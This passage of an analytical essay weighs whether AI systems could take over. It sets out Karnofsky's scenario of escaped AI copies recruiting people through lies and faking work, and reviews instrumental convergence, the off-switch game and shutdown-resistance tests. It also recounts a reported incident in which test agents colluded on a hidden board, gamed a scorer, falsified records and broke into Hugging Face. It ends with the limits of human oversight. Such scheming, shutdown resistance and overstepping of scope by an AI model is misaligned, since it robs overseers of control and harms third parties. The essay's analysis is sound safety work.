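People could switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the copies to prepare for this by recruiting people with money, promises, threats or lies. These recruits would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Alternatively, the copies could stay on their developer's servers and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. Karnofsky calls a place where the copies can operate safely an "AI headquarters". It could eventually have weapons, or enough human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it.

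Restricting AI to a small number of copies might not prevent a takeover. If anyone could rent most of the world's computing power, one escaped copy with a few human allies could rent some, make money and make more copies of itself. To outsiders, the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm.

Karnofsky invites anyone who doubts that programs without bodies could be dangerous to imagine a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. The comparison is persuasive in showing that such programs could have the means to do harm, because company directors and generals also do most of their work by giving instructions to other people.

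Karnofsky's numbers are less certain. If training took a thousandth as much computing and each copy still needed the same amount to run, there would be 300,000 copies, which is closer to the staff of a large company than the population of a country. Three hundred million copies of the same trader would also compete with one another for the same profits. A site that could train such a system would be among the largest in the world and would need very large power lines, so a hidden headquarters would probably have to be much smaller or spread across many buildings. Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would side with each other rather than with the people using them, which is a separate question from how much they could control.

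### What phones add

An AI could use phones to recruit people. A phone's location shows where its owner is, and its microphone can pick up what people nearby are saying. The AI could message the owner directly, perhaps posing as a boss or a relative, and pay people for jobs through payment apps. Phones would let it learn about people and influence them, but not use physical force.

An AI system can get physical work done without robots by influencing people to do it. In a harmless example, Waymo uses gig workers to shut car doors that passengers leave open. A podcast interview by Luisa Rodriguez includes a more ambitious version, in which AI systems far more capable than any person coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. The workers supply the dexterity that robots lack, and they don't need to know who is instructing them or why.

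People recruited to do the work in place of robots can refuse, misunderstand or tell somebody. If a system sent a million suspicious job offers and persuaded one person in a thousand, it would gain a thousand helpers, but another 999,000 people would have seen the offer and could report it. Offers that looked like ordinary work would raise less alarm, but they would limit the system to tasks close to ordinary work.

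Phones are probably more useful for keeping power than for seizing it. A ruler who knows where everyone goes and whom they talk to can find the organisers of a strike before it starts, but still needs someone to arrest them.

### One replacement chip, from mine to server

An AI that ruled people could make them maintain its computers, but one that killed everyone would have to maintain them without human help. This is the basis of the dependence argument. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed the people who run power grids and make chips would destroy the system that sustains it. A capable AI might be able to learn their jobs, but engineers pick up much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience rather than from manuals, and other companies have found this knowledge hard to copy. To be confident of replacing these workers, the AI would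 first have to test the whole supply chain without them. Munroe similarly argues that a nuclear attack on people would also hit computers, because the two tend to be in the same places and the weapons' electromagnetic pulses destroy electronics.

Replacing a burnt-out processor in a data centre takes a lot of work, starting in a quartz mine, where workers blast and crush the rock. Furnace crews heat the quartz with coal and wood chips to produce fairly pure silicon. A chemical plant turns the silicon into a vapour, distils it and turns it back into an almost perfectly pure solid. Another factory melts the solid, draws out a single large crystal and saws it into thin discs called wafers.

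A chip plant then spends roughly three months building circuits on each wafer. Robots carry the wafers between machines and people rarely touch them, but engineers adjust the machines and technicians replace worn parts. Another plant cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and solders the good ones to boards. Pilots, dockers or truck drivers get the new board to the data centre, where a technician replaces the dead one with it.

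Machines already do most of the heavy and precise work along this route. People do the maintenance and deal with surprises, which are the hardest jobs for robots. Each stage also has its own supply chain. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay on automating physical production, points out that making chips requires machine tools and dies as well as refined silicon, and that the whole economy needs energy, roads and bridges.

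An AI could manage without new chips for a while. If 10% of its chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.9 \approx 6.6$ years. Electricity is more urgent, because power stations need fuel and storms bring down lines. Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American power companies and their suppliers will need around half a million more workers by 2030. Many of these jobs take three or four years to learn. Only 45,000 people entered energy apprenticeships in 2024, when the industry needed 65,000. For now, the growth of AI is increasing the amount of human labour that data centres need.

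Some people reply that an AI could rebuild from very little. With one chip running on a solar panel and two remotely operated robots, it could scavenge more chips and panels and slowly build more robots from spare parts. It wouldn't need the power grid, and with nobody left to fight, it wouldn't need to hurry. But this assumes robots that can repair and build other robots from scrap, and today's robots have trouble with an unfamiliar gripper. If the robots wore out faster than they could build replacements, the AI would eventually stop running too.

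An AI's dependence on people would deter it from killing them only if it wanted to keep running and judged its own needs correctly. An AI that could achieve its goal before the power failed, or one that made a mistake, could kill billions of people and then stop working. Dependence would also protect people's lives more than their freedom, since an AI that needs engineers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to let them make decisions.

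### How robots would weaken the dependence argument

Robots matter least for causing a disaster, because the weapons and infrastructure already exist. They matter more for holding power, because soldiers and police can refuse orders and robots under the AI's control wouldn't. They matter most if the AI has to survive without people, which today's AI systems could not do.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra considers this plausible within five to ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the two argue over the state of humanoid robots, the profit motive and workers' tacit knowledge.

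Cotra's ten years end in January 2036, and Brooks expects robots' hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond that year. They are unlikely to both be right unless an AI finds a way to run mines and chip plants without good hands. Brooks has the better record on robots, and the small number of humanoids being made also supports his view. If every humanoid shipped in 2025 had gone to work on the American power grid, they would have filled less than 4% of the half a million additional jobs. Ten years therefore looks optimistic, and five much too short.

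Industry's move toward running without people is easier to predict than its timing. Power companies that can't find enough workers have good reason to buy robots, and so do mines and chip plants. Those purchases could help an AI survive without people, even if nobody planned for that. The owners would also do the testing that AI Impacts thinks would hold an AI back. If a mine ran for five years with nobody on site, any AI with access to the company's records would have proof that it could.

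As robots take over repair work, people could lose the ability to do it themselves. Vermeer and colleagues warn that this might leave too few trained humans to repair infrastructure after an attack through robots. People would then depend on the machines to keep infrastructure running, instead of the other way around.

Still, automating most of the chain would not be enough. If it contained 100 essential jobs and robots had a 99% chance of mastering each, they would have only about a 37% chance of mastering all of them ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). This understates their chances because it treats the jobs as independent, and a robot that can repair a pump in a mine can probably repair one in a power station. But if even one job could only be done by people, the supply of chips could eventually stop if they stopped doing it. Ten million robots driving taxis and carrying boxes would therefore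 leave an AI dependent on people, while a much smaller number spread across mines, power stations and chip plants might not.

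## Whether a general system would act against the people running it

An AI system could control power stations, bank accounts and a fleet of robots without becoming a Skynet, as long as it used them only as its operators wished. Premise 4 of the convergence argument is that the system would pursue something its operators don't want. Machines can hurt people for several reasons, but most don't involve the conflict with operators that the argument requires.

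Suppose the warehouse's security robot locks a fire door with a night worker still inside. It may have misidentified her as an intruder, which is an error. The company may have told it to lock every door at ten o'clock no matter who was inside, so it obeyed a harmful order. Or the guard may have told it never to lock that door on anyone, and it locked the door anyway because its target is zero thefts and open doors let thieves in. Only the last case is the conflict in premise 4, because the robot is pursuing a goal in a way its operators have forbidden.

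Such a conflict requires neither malice nor self-awareness, and a self-aware robot could still do exactly as the guard asked.

The difference between an error, an order and a conflict matters most when somebody tries to fix the problem. Engineers can correct an error by retraining the recognition software, and the company can withdraw a bad order. But if the robot is pursuing its target of zero thefts against instructions, the engineers' correction is another obstacle, and a capable enough system might look for a way around it. Someone who sees only the locked door can't tell whether the robot misunderstood the guard or overrode him.

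### Why staying switched on is useful

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine might have a reason to prevent this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his argument that even a robot indifferent to its own survival has to avoid being switched off if that would stop it from finishing its task. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, often gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

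The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012, and it is now known as *instrumental convergence*. Some sub-goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, improve the chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. A program that manages a pension fund and one that designs bridges have very different goals, but both could do more if they kept running and had more computing power.

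Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put this on a mathematical footing in 2021. In a simplified version of their argument, a machine can either switch itself off, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with $n$ places where it could stay for good. If nobody knows what the machine values, each of these $n+1$ outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it prefers to switch itself off is

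$$P(\text{off}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The chance is one in three with two places in the room, and one in a hundred with 99. The real theorem doesn't assume equal chances. It shows that, of all the ways to shuffle a machine's values among the possible states, at least as many favour the option that keeps more states within reach as favour the other. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such machines would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

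### From useful to sought

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI systems would disempower humanity therefore has to show that they would want power enough to accept that catastrophe in order to get it. Showing that power would be useful to them, or even that they would seek some of it, isn't enough.

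Premise 4 requires much less than this, since a robot that locks one forbidden door already satisfies it. But for a Skynet-style outcome, the system would have to keep going even when the next step would kill people on a huge scale. Thorstad's objection is therefore more about how severe a conflict would be than whether one would occur.

He also attacks the theorem by adding another room, which he calls Dreamland. A machine that enters can never leave, but it can move freely among a vast number of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The theorem implies that most machines would choose Dreamland because it offers the most options. If they would, designers have an easy way to make machines safe. But if machines would treat the ways of counting sheep as much the same, the number of options is a poor guide to what they will do, and the argument about shutdown fails for the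 same reason.

This is a good argument against counting options, but it weakens Omohundro's version less. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on until it has fetched the coffee, regardless of how many other states it could be in.

Thorstad's most important point is that training doesn't pick an AI system's values at random, just as his upbringing didn't pick his at random. There are many more ways to wrong an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make him likely to rob her. Whether a system will seek power therefore depends on how people trained it, which the theorem leaves out.

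Training can go wrong. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. He replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. That is reassuring about the model's grasp of ethics, but a model that rejects an obviously monstrous plan can still behave badly during a long, difficult task.

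Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, for the view that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. Omohundro's argument shows that the task itself can give it a reason. But LeCun is right that nothing forces a machine to put its task above an instruction to stop, and designers can try to train it to put the instruction first.

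The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told National Geographic that he doesn't find the idea of an AI turning on humanity plausible "in the slightest" (Stone, 2025, *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*). He thinks people who fear it are attributing the values of Silicon Valley founders to machines, especially the pursuit of growth at all costs. He may well be right about why the idea appeals to people in the technology industry, but that doesn't make the idea false. That industry also trains the machines, largely by rewarding them for results, which could give a system something like the attitude Chiang describes.

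### The off-switch game

LeCun's objection raises the question of how to build a machine that has an incentive to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this with a simple game between a robot and a person. The robot can carry out its plan before the person can intervene, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

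Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6\times 10 - 0.4\times 10 = 2$$

A person who never made a mistake would allow the plan when it was good and stop it when it was bad, so waiting would be worth $0.6\times10 = 6$. Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

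$$0.6\times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4\times 10\,e = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 as long as $e$ is below 0.4. The robot therefore does better by waiting for a supervisor who is wrong a third of the time, but not for one who is wrong half the time.

The same calculation works for any probability $p$ that the plan is good. Acting is worth $20p-10$ and waiting is worth $10p-10e$, so for a plan that is more likely to be good than bad, waiting wins when

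$$e < 1-p$$

The robot should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong about the plan than the robot is. If the robot is 99% sure of its plan, the person has to be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the robot is certain, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth $10-10e$. It gains nothing by asking a perfect supervisor, who would approve the plan anyway, and it expects to lose by asking any other. This is dangerous because a robot can be certain of a plan that is wrong.

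A robot should sometimes ignore a person's commands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's calculations, this makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows when it has more options to choose from.

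The model covers a single decision and assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about beliefs and human error as usually unrealistic, and therefore extends the result to any pattern of either.

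A much bigger assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person. Her decision to press the switch is then evidence that the plan was probably bad. A robot whose only goal is a high score on a test learns nothing about its score from her disapproval, so it has no reason to wait for her, however uncertain it is. The game shows that a machine with the person's good as its goal should accept correction if it knows it could be wrong, but training a machine to have that goal is still the hard part.

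### Tests with a shutdown button

Researchers have begun to test whether current models let people switch them off. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a patrolling robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate of resistance on the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

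The same organisation had run a much larger experiment with software alone. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen language models had a simple task to finish when a shutdown was due. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown. The results depended heavily on the wording and position of the instructions, but some models interfered in as many as 97% of trials despite explicit instructions not to.

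Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models in the earlier software tests were confused about their instructions, not trying to preserve themselves. The models had been told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, but the instructions didn't make clear enough which came first. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small test of this explanation by a participant in one of its projects. With Palisade's wording, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs. When the participant rewrote the instructions so that shutdown clearly had the highest priority, it resisted in none of 100.

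This is good evidence for DeepMind's reading, at least for o4-mini, although a true failure rate of up to about 3% could still produce no failures in 100 runs. But the original wording, which asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", was hard to misunderstand. It seems more likely that the model was weighing two instructions against each other and sometimes gave too much weight to the task. That is a mild form of the conflict in premise 4, and clearer instructions were enough to remove it.

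The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told Stone that in many experiments AI systems show "a sense of self-preservation", but the results of the shutdown tests can be explained without one. A model whose only goal is to finish its arithmetic has a reason to keep the computer running until it is done, as Omohundro predicted. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute suggests that models may instead be imitating the many stories about rogue AI in their training data. She asks what difference that would make to the people affected. It would make none to them, but it would matter to an engineer, who would change the instructions if the model was confused and the training data if it was imitating those stories.

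All these tests are limited because the researchers deliberately created the conflict between the task and the shutdown. The tests show what a model can do in such a conflict, but not how often one would arise in ordinary use.

### The Hugging Face breach

Nobody planned the conflict behind "Skynet Day". In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, to decide what safeguards they needed. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible because the program's weakness could not be used to get the flag.

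The main sources for the sequence of events are two reports published on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a place where it was not supposed to communicate |
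| 8 July | Agents in the hacking test set up a new shared message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working logins for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join in |
| 12 July | Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish |
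| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. Most ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had never intended to release. They split up the work, gave each other assignments and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective".

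Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But the paper that describes ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They were apparently looking for clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

METR's evidence for this is what the agents wrote while reasoning about what to do next. Of the 100 agents it examined, all of which joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. METR judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These percentages are rough, because METR used AI systems to sort the motives and didn't have time to check the results in detail. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis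 on looking up answers, but both accounts describe an attempt to cheat on a test. The attempt was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag.

### An error, an order or a conflict

Nothing in the reports suggests malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate the breach told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, but METR found that their deception was nearly always aimed at the automated scorer, and that they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

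The agents were partly doing what they were told. OpenAI had asked them to hack, and it had turned off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see how well they could do it. But nobody had told them to break into another company, and the test was supposed to keep them off the internet.

The agents' own reasoning, quoted in METR's August report, is strong evidence against Fortune's initially plausible suggestion in late July that the models might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts that METR checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment.

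This is the forbidden pursuit of a goal that premise 4 describes, and it involved no robot, camera or phone. It also weakens Thorstad's reply that language models understand what people want, because these agents often understood it quite well, and METR found that their ethical concerns very rarely limited what they did. Some agents did refuse to take part after reading the message board. Two agents were using a computer that agents had hacked when one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. The other vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it.

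The incident also shows how much the off-switch game depends on its assumption that the machine wants what is good for people. The agents were very uncertain about the scorer, but not about what OpenAI wanted. A robot in the game would have asked a person to settle its doubts, whereas the agents attacked a company that might have the answer. Out of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was going on, and none did so.

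### What the agents were willing to give up

According to the idea of instrumental convergence, systems with many different goals will seek the same useful things. The agents' behavior matched this in one respect. They had different tasks, but OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. Among METR's 100 agents, 66 expressed a broader interest in acquiring shared equipment or logins, which nobody had programmed them to want.

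The agents were much less attached to continuing to run. Several of the group's experiments required an agent to risk crashing or to end its own run so that the others could learn something about the scorer, and agents volunteered. Some recruited others, preferably ones with little time left. One recruit wrote that its "gut" told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but then reasoned that the benefit to the others was greater.

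This counts against the view that every capable AI has a survival instinct. It fits better with Omohundro's argument that survival matters to a machine only as a way to reach its goal. Many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing a flag they had not earned, so they had little reason to keep running. But a system that doesn't care about its own survival is not necessarily easier to control, because switching off one agent does little if it has already passed its work to the others.

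The message board also changed what individual agents were prepared to do. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent held back because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Tested alone, that agent might have seemed reasonably well behaved. METR thinks the group also reached technical milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is an example of the collective capability that Goemans and colleagues warned about, although every agent in the group was already a skilled hacker.

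### What training had to do with it

Thorstad asked for facts about training, and OpenAI's report supplies some. During one of the training runs that produced the experimental model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected the systems around them and tested the limits of their tools. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which made it more likely. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI thinks this began when models that had learned to cooperate on shared tasks started cooperating where they weren't supposed to.

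The agents had also learned not to give up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent that could have reported that its task was impossible and stopped would have had no reason to look for Hugging Face. OpenAI now says it is training models to report impossible tasks and stop.

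So the behaviour arose because a company rewarded success, sometimes including success by cheating, and then set tasks at which honest work could not succeed. The cause wasn't that nearly all possible goals lead to power. This makes the conflict easier to fix than instrumental convergence alone would suggest. In OpenAI's later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

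But developers will probably keep rewarding success, and people will keep giving AI systems tasks that turn out to be impossible. OpenAI also measured the factor of 100 itself, on a test it designed after the fact. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. To establish that independently, outsiders would need to run the models themselves and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

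The breach is much better evidence that a future conflict is possible than of how severe it would be. The agents cheated on a test and broke into a company, but they didn't try to hurt anybody, and controlling people would not have raised their scores. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One agent discovered that it could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It wrote that doing so would pose huge ethical risks and left the machines alone, but it kept using the logins that had let it in.

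## Whether people could notice and stop it in time

Hugging Face shut out the last of OpenAI's agents two days after they broke in, and eight days before the public learned whose agents they were. People stopped that attack before most of them understood it. Premise 5 of the convergence argument is that in a worse case, people would not notice, judge and stop the system in time, and could not regain control afterwards.

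A supervisor needs true information about what a system is doing, time to judge it, authority to act on that judgement, and a way to stop the system that works without causing worse harm than it prevents. The supervisor's control loop also needs what Chin and colleagues, borrowing from cybernetics, call *requisite variety*: enough power, speed and reach to deal with whatever gets in the way. For example, a person who can see a runaway train perfectly but has only a weak hand brake lacks requisite variety.

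| System | True information | Time to judge | Authority to act | A stop that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Workers can see the arm | Under a second for someone within its reach | Anyone near the red button | Yes, at the cost of some lost production |
| Robotaxi fleet | Staff rely on what the cars send | Seconds for one car, perhaps hours for a fault in all of them | The company, or a regulator through its permits | Yes, but stranded cars can block roads |
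| Power grid | Control rooms rely on remote sensors | Minutes or less once failures spread | Grid operators | Partly, because disconnecting areas leaves people without power |
| Missile warning | Officers rely on satellites and radar | Minutes | Officers judge the alarm and a national leader decides | Only before launch, because nobody can recall a missile |

Factory robots are the easiest case, but even with them nobody relies on human reflexes. A typical robot stands behind a fence, and an engineer with plenty of time to think decided years earlier that opening the gate would stop it.

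Oversight that works for one driverless taxi can fail for a thousand. In the San Francisco power cut, a person needed only a moment to answer each car's request, but the requests all came at once. Regulators also depend on what a company shows them. After the Cruise accident in 2023, California's regulator said the company had not at first shown it the video of the car dragging the pedestrian.

Without true information, the other three can be useless. In August 2003 the alarm software in an Ohio power company's control room failed without warning on the screens, and for more than an hour the operators didn't realise how much trouble their network was in. The collapse then spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power. Investigators concluded that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented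 the wider blackout. The operators had the authority and equipment to do this but didn't know they needed to.

### Fourteen seconds in May 2010

People can stop a failure themselves only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the first sign of trouble until the damage happens. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, linked trading programs made $t_{\text{harm}}$ far too short. The US market regulators reconstructed the events in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

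An investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its sales to equal 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-speed trading programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

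In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell 1.7% in about the same time. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price steadied and began to recover.

The pause didn't cover individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before, some for a cent a share and others for $100,000. Exchanges cancelled them afterwards. (Prosecutors later said that a trader working from his parents' house in London had contributed to the crash with fake orders.)

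Nobody could have understood the crash and ordered a halt within 14 seconds, so people had oversight only because they had written the rule in advance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) compares such *circuit breakers* to the automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors and the disconnection of unstable parts of a power grid. They suit what the paper calls *accidental* loss of control, where systems interact too fast and separating them ends the danger. In *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

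The trading programs were not working against the pause. An adversarial system with access to the threshold could keep its activity just below it. Circuit breakers also work best when a false alarm does little harm, and a mistaken pause at the exchange would have delayed traders by only five seconds.

### Two false alarms

A false alarm of a nuclear attack could lead to millions of deaths. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet launch. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that test software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning display. The same false attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces.

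Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without him on board. Missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate.

A better-known story may be about this alarm or a different one. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that William Odom, a military aide, rang President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles. Carter would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. Odom rang again and said there were 2,200. Brzezinski, convinced that the United States had to hit back, was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The archive's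 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, when NORAD's computers produced another false alarm. The Pentagon blamed that one on a faulty 46-cent chip.

The Soviet Union had its own alarm on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge whether they were real. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he doubted them mainly because a real American attack would have begun with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

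The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says Petrov broke his instructions by not reporting the apparent launches to his superiors. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) says he told his commander that the system was giving false information. Either way, he was guessing. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) quotes him as saying that 23 minutes passed before he realised nothing had happened. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

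In both countries, people held back because they could compare the alarm with something else. Petrov's main argument would not have worked in the American case, since an all-out attack might well involve 2,200 missiles. The Americans could tell the alarm was false because sensors that didn't share the fault showed no attack. The difference for premise 5 is that the NORAD computer was only broken, whereas an AI system that wanted to start a war could choose a convincing number of missiles. It would still have to deceive the satellites and radar, or the people reading them.

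### What the record can't prove

These cases show that people can recognise a false alarm under great pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often people would succeed. The National Security Archive's records include at least six false alarms, and Petrov's makes at least seven. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. The archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that on 3 October 1979, Odom heard that a submarine had fired a missile off Oregon and wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes". The other four were the November alarm and three in May and June 1980.

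If each of the seven false alarms had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, all of them would still have ended peacefully about 48% of the time ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$). This is only an illustration, since the alarms were not equally serious, but it shows that a peaceful record is compatible with a high risk. The record is also affected by selection, because if one of the alarms had ended in nuclear war, far fewer people would be able to compile lists of them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) similarly suggests that the apparent strength of the taboo on nuclear weapons may reflect *survivorship bias*.

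Harold Brown, then US defence secretary, told President Carter in 1980 that there would be more false alarms but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, was less confident. He argued that the same alarm during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led nervous officials to send up the bombers. Soviet officers might then have seen the takeoffs on their own screens. When journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, an official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

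### When the machine is usually right

Petrov was suspicious partly because the system was new. He might have trusted a system that had been right for ten years, which is how automation bias can weaken oversight as machines improve.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

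Experience helped the radiologists, but it didn't remove the problem. They could also check the suggestion against the X-ray in front of them, an advantage that a missile-warning officer lacks. Officers who spent twenty seconds on each name Lavender produced had less information to judge by than the radiologists did.

A supervisor is sometimes right to trust a machine. A radiologist who ignored a good program, for example, would miss cancers. But too much trust is hardest to notice when the machine rarely makes mistakes.

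### Human control on paper

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made similar statements.

The 2024 statement was valuable, partly because the two governments agreed on so little else about AI, but it was a political statement, not a treaty with inspections. It also dealt mainly with authority, whereas the danger at NORAD in 1979 was that people in full control of the decision would base it on a false display. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models could still shape the assessments and options that reach a leader who makes the final decision alone.

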